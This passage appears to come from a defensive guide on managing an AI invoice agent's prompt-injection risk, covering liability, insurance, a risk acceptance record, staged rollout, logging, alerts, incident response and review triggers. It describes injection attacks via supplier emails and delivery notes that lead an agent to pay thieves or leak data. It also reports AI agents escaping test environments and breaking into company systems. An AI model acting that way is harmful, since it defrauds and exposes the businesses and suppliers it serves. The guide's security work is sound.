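New legislation may settle some of this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. Liability had become an urgent question by August, when Stan (2026) described in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* how OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

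Regulators can act under existing law. Brinsa writes that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that US authorities have already taken action against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their security safeguards before a breach. If the invoice company privately accepts that its agent may pay a thief, it shouldn't tell suppliers that the agent is secure against fraud.

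### Contracts and insurance

The company's contract with its software supplier probably limits how much the supplier would pay for a loss. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For the invoice company, that would be $30,000, a twentieth of the estimated cost of a leak. A customer with some bargaining power could ask for a higher cap for data breaches. Smaller customers may find it easier to get prompt warning of successful attacks and advance notice of changes to the model or its safeguards.

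Insurance wording is changing quickly, with some changes widening cover and others narrowing it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from general liability policies. The last category can include some privacy claims, so the exclusion could affect a company whose agent leaks personal details.

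Some cyber insurance policies now explicitly include AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes wording under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and payment instructions sent through a deepfake count as transfer fraud. But a policy with a headline limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, which is less than the invoice company's estimated loss from a leak. The article also warns that a policy that pays for security failures might not cover a loss like the deletion at PocketOS if no attacker caused it.

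The company should ask its insurer to state in writing whether it would cover each of two incidents. In the first, an email makes the agent pay a thief, and no employee is deceived. In the second, the agent deletes records by mistake. If the insurer won't give a definite answer, the company should leave insurance out of its risk calculation.

### The one-page acceptance record

The record should be short enough for the person signing it to read in full. This one is for the invoice agent, and all its details are invented.

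| Entry | What the record states |
|---|---|
| System | The invoice agent, with its product version, model and settings |
| Purpose and benefit | Processing supplier invoices, saving about 1,500 hours a year |
| Reach | Reads supplier mail, price lists and one supplier's record at a time; pays accounts on file; replies to addresses on file |
| Worst case with the limits working | $50,000 stolen before the weekly check, and suppliers' payment histories disclosed to thieves |
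| Worst case if the limits fail | $5 million, which would ruin the company |
| Limits that the acceptance depends on | Read-only records, one supplier per session, $5,000 per payment and $10,000 per day without approval |
| Expected loss | About $6,000 a year, including harm to suppliers; much higher if an attacker has practised on the product |
| Evidence | The company's own test, with 4 successes in 500 attempts, and a check that each limit works |
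| Harm to others | Suppliers may face fraud; the company has told them about the agent and will compensate them |
| Conditions | The payment tool goes off if anyone reports a working attack or a limit stops working |
| Owner and expiry | The finance director, by name and signature; expires after six months |

The record needs both worst cases. If it gave only the $50,000 loss, a later administrator might expand the agent's permissions to fix a minor inconvenience without realising that the existing limits protected the company from a $5 million loss.

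A bad record might read: "Prompt injection risk: low. The supplier's tests show a 0% attack success rate. Approved by the AI steering group." No named person has accepted the risk, so nobody has to explain the decision or notice when it goes out of date. The only evidence is a score from a company that wants to make the sale. Even an accurate score may prove little if the tests covered a different kind of agent. The 0% that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5, for example, came from browser tests, so it is weak evidence about the invoice agent.

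The most serious fault is that the worst case is missing. "Low" could mean a small chance of losing $5,000 or a small chance of losing the company, and a steering group could approve a risk to the company while thinking only $5,000 was at stake.

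## Keeping the decision valid after deployment

The acceptance record for the invented invoice agent describes the agent as it was on the day the finance director signed. Before the record expires six months later, the model, its tools, its data and its attackers may all change, even if the company does nothing.

The supplier may change the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its guide for developers, says the new model behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways. The guide has a section for people who approve an agent's steps as it works.

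A service the company trusts may also start sending instructions to the company's agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them.

Data accumulates as employees save files and new suppliers register, so a leak gets more expensive each month. Attackers' tools improve too. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a CISA alert of 30 November about AI tools that carry out intrusions. CISA says these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers work faster and target more organisations. The alert covers intrusions in general, but if such tools also let attackers send injections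 faster and to more organisations, the invoice agent will read more hostile messages a year than the company planned for.

### When another model answers

Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 show how much can depend on software outside the model. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5.1 for signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The switch is meant to stop people from misusing the newer model's abilities, but it also means the older model has to resist any injection.

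In the coding test with Gray Swan's first adaptive attacker, Anthropic found that 95% of the requests that received a valid response went to Opus 4.8, and that attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and no attack on them succeeded. Combining the two groups gives

$$0.95 \times 9.77\% + 0.05 \times 0\% \approx 9.3\%$$

which is almost exactly the 9.26% that Anthropic published as Fable 5.1's attack success rate. That figure was therefore mostly a measurement of Opus 4.8.

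With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests were rerouted to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so attacks must have succeeded on roughly nine in ten of the rerouted requests.

These results don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks by itself. The classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 received, and those requests may have contained weaker attacks than those sent to Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would give both models the same requests.

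Rerouting to an older model didn't always affect how often attacks succeeded. On the fixed set of attacks, Opus 4.8 did about as well as Fable 5.1, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs compared with four in 5,471. But in the browser tests without safeguards, older models took over in 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. About 12% of the rerouted attempts succeeded, compared with less than 1% of the rest.

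A customer could easily have missed this problem before September. In its June system card, Anthropic summarised its results for Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and applied them "by extension" to Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quoted that card's 0.41% success rate for adaptive coding attacks. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 9.70% for Fable 5 with rerouting. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so rerouting may not explain the whole increase.

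Ordinary use would have given little warning either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but in the September coding test, 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 that received a valid response went to the older model. An average over all customers is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will trigger for an agent under attack.

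The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, argues that customers are buying the model, the classifier and the fallback model together. The three should therefore be tested together. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also published guidance on how the software around a model affects an agent's security. According to paddo, Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards now block 60% fewer harmless requests. That is welcome, but each such adjustment changes which requests go to the older fallback model, even if the product's name stays the same.

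The invoice company should therefore test the agent with its usual routing switched on, record which model answers each request, and repeat the test whenever the routing changes. Invoices will rarely trigger a classifier, but one for penetration testing or laboratory chemicals might. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse flagged requests instead of passing them to another model. If the company's product offers that setting, a clerk could handle the few invoices the agent refuses.

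### Widening access in stages

Australia's cyber security agency and its overseas counterparts advise starting small and widening an agent's access as trust builds (Dynamic Business, *Letting AI act for you?*). Singapore's government published similar guidance in January, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Mondaq, it recommends testing an agent before deployment, then deploying it gradually with continuous monitoring.

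"As trust builds" doesn't specify what counts as a reason for trust. Before each stage, the company needs to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next one. The plan for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented figures.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Read invented mail and records, and use a payment tool with no bank connected | Every limit holds when testers try to break it, and no attack causes a loss the company has ruled out |
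| Read-only access | Read real mail and records, and draft payments and replies for clerks | In 600 invoices, the agent makes no more mistakes than clerks do, and the logs show no unexplained access |
| Small group | Pay and answer 20 suppliers, with limits of $500 per payment and $1,000 a day | A month of payments matches suppliers' statements, staff notice planted attacks, and a rehearsed shutdown works |
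| Wider access | Deal with all suppliers that haven't asked for a clerk, within the limits in the acceptance record | Regular reviews find no reason to go back a stage |

Read-only access can still expose data, because the agent now sees real records. Before granting it, the company has to block the ways data could leak out, including any images or link previews that load when a clerk opens a draft.

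A few weeks of real work are enough to learn about ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads no amounts in 600 invoices, its true error rate is probably below 0.5%. The same weeks show much less about attacks, because attacks are rare. If successful attacks happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The company expected one successful attack every two years, so *λ* is 0.5 per year and the chance of eight weeks without one is 93%. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 46%. That result is strong evidence only against rates above about 19 successful attacks a year. The company would need six years without a successful attack to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than its estimate, and by then both the model and the attackers would have changed.

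Even those calculations are optimistic. During the small-group stage, the agent deals with only 20 of the company's 900 suppliers, so it will probably see few hostile messages. A period with no reported leaks may also include one that nobody has discovered.

Meanwhile, the people supervising the agent may become less careful. Fintech News Singapore reports that the agency behind Singapore's framework warns of automation bias, in which users trust a system too much because it has been reliable so far. To counter this, the company can send harmless test injections to the live mailbox. These test whether the agent resists them and whether anyone notices, neither of which can be established from a month without incidents.

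### What to log

David C suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, which could include all the model's inputs and outputs, its tool use and its calls to other systems. For each tool call, McKerchar recommends recording who made it and when, the tool and its parameters (with sensitive values removed), the target system, details of the response, and whether the call succeeded.

The invoice company also logs which model answered, the source of each piece of text the model had read, and any human approval. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the log should include each change to them, because McKerchar treats writing to memory as a security event. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

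Full logs copy suppliers' private details into another system, so the company should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period. The logs also contain any injections the agent has read, so another AI agent that searches them for problems is reading untrusted content and needs limits too.

### Signs of an attack in progress

Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so David C recommends responding to failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. A mistyped invoice number may be an innocent mistake, but a request to pay an account that isn't on file is more suspicious because the agent has no good reason to make it.

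Unusual recipients and actions unrelated to the task are also warning signs. The invoice agent shouldn't try to look up a second supplier while handling an email from the first, or search for passwords when its job is to check a price. For outgoing traffic, McKerchar suggests looking for large uploads, connections at unusual hours, and requests to newly registered or uncategorised websites.

A sudden increase in volume can expose an attack that uses only permitted actions. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the software company WorkOS noticed an unusually high number of queries to its customer database on 30 October and traced them to an internal sales tool. WorkOS later said that, by a researcher's account, the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment. This attack came from outside, but the same signal would also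 be useful for detecting an injection into WorkOS's own agent. However, WorkOS noticed the intrusion only when the agent retrieved records in bulk, five days after the first confirmed access on 25 October.

Too many false alarms soon make staff stop reading alerts carefully, which is almost as bad as having no alerts. If the invoice agent makes 96,000 tool calls a year and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 960 false alarms, or about four every working day. Even if the alarm also caught all 50 hostile messages that arrive in a year, only about one alert in 20 would be real. The company therefore sends a person an immediate alert only when the agent tries to cross one of its limits. It puts weaker signals in a daily list and investigates if several occur in the same session.

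### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

Ordinary plans for dealing with a hacked computer don't cover everything an incident involving an agent requires. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Handling a suspected injection involves five steps.

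1. Stop the agent by disabling its account and tools, and cancel anything it has scheduled. Asking the agent to stop isn't enough, because an attacker may be influencing what it does next.
2. Revoke every credential on the agent's map, then try each old one to confirm that it no longer works. Cline's incident grew worse because the company had deleted the wrong credential.
3. Save the logs and a copy of the agent's memory before changing either, so that investigators can see what happened.
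4. Clear the memory, or restore a version from before the agent read the first hostile message.
5. Trace everything the agent touched, starting from that message and not from the moment someone noticed the attack.

Tracing an injection takes longest when agents share information. McKerchar distinguishes four kinds of injection: those that end with the session, those that stay in memory, those that pass to another agent in a message, and those that enter a store many agents read. In the last case, the company has to check every agent that has read from the store since the attack, and some may belong to other companies. It can use the map to list where the injection could have gone, then check the logs to find where it went.

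The invoice agent's payments don't go out until the next afternoon, so if staff stop it on the day of an attack, they can cancel whatever it scheduled that day. If they take a week, they may have to ask a bank to recover $50,000. The company should therefore rehearse the shutdown and time it, including once when the person who usually runs it is away. If no clerks are ready to take over the agent's work, managers may restart it before anyone knows what went wrong.

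### Events that reopen the decision

An expiry date alone would leave the finance director relying on an outdated record for up to six months. The record should also list events that require an earlier review.

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A new tool, data source or permission | Redraw the map and look for new paths to a serious loss |
| A change of model, settings, filters or routing | Repeat the attack scenarios and the ordinary invoices |
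| A published attack on a similar product | Find out whether the attack depends on something this agent has |
| A near miss | Find out what stopped the attack, and what would have happened without it |
| The expiry date | Check every entry in the record, including the benefit |

New attacks are published too often for the company to repeat the whole assessment each time. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin reported. One attack involved poisoned memory, which the company can rule out in a few minutes if the invoice agent keeps no notes between sessions.

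Near misses usually get too little attention because nobody has lost any money. Suppose an email containing injected instructions makes the agent request a payment, and the payment tool refuses it. The company should check whether other customers have received the same email, and test what else the attacker could have made the agent request within the limits.

The company also needs to know when something has changed. Its contract can require the supplier to announce changes to the model or its routing, and software can compare the agent's permissions with the acceptance record every night. McKerchar adds that a person should approve any change to an agent's tools, credentials or outgoing connections. The agent may propose a change but must not be able to make it, or an injection could give it powers that outlast the session.

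The agent's permissions during a review depend on the event that prompted it. A new data source can stay disconnected until the finance director decides. A model update may already be live, so the company can return the agent to the small-group limits until it has repeated the tests. After a working attack on the same product, the company turns off the payment tool, as already specified in the record.

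### The invoice agent and the shared drive

Three months after launch, the accounts team in the invented example asks for the agent to be able to search the team's shared drive and reply to suppliers in its own words. Suppliers often write to ask why the company hasn't paid for a delivery, and the answer is usually in a document on the drive. The change would save 200 hours of clerks' time a year, worth $10,800.

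Granting this seemingly small request would remove the limits that restrict the agent to one supplier per email and to standard messages. The drive holds contracts and bank details for all 900 suppliers. A thief who controls one supplier's mailbox could use an injection to make the agent search for other suppliers' details and include them in its reply. The drive also contains a forgotten spreadsheet with a password for the finance system, so the $5 million loss might become possible again.

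The payment caps would still work, but they do nothing about a leak. Using the earlier estimates of one successful attack every two years, with 35% of successes causing a $600,000 leak, the expected cost is

$$0.5 \times 0.35 \times \$600{,}000 = \$105{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

which is almost ten times the benefit, before counting the password. The finance director refuses the request and has someone remove the spreadsheet and change the password, since any employee with access to the drive could have found them.

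The team then proposes a narrower change, in which software will copy only delivery notes into a separate folder for each supplier. While the agent handles a supplier's email, it can read only that supplier's folder. A new standard message will give the delivery date and quantity received, which software will take from fixed fields. The change will save 150 hours a year, worth $8,100, and cost about $2,000 a year to run.

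Delivery notes are a new source of untrusted content, because suppliers and haulage firms write them. They also make an older fraud easier, because a thief can support a false invoice with a false delivery note if the agent accepts any note as proof that goods arrived. The company therefore lets the agent count a delivery only if warehouse staff have recorded it.

Before connecting the folders, the company repeats its 100 attack scenarios and adds 20 in which the injection is in a delivery note. All 20 new attacks fail, but their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so the finance director relies mainly on the separate folders and the standard messages. The agent starts with read-only access to the folders of the original 20 suppliers, and clerks check its answers before sending them.

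The director signs a new record, which adds the folder permissions to the limits the acceptance depends on. An administrator reorganising the drive could later remove the separation these permissions provide without changing the agent, so the nightly check now covers the folders too.
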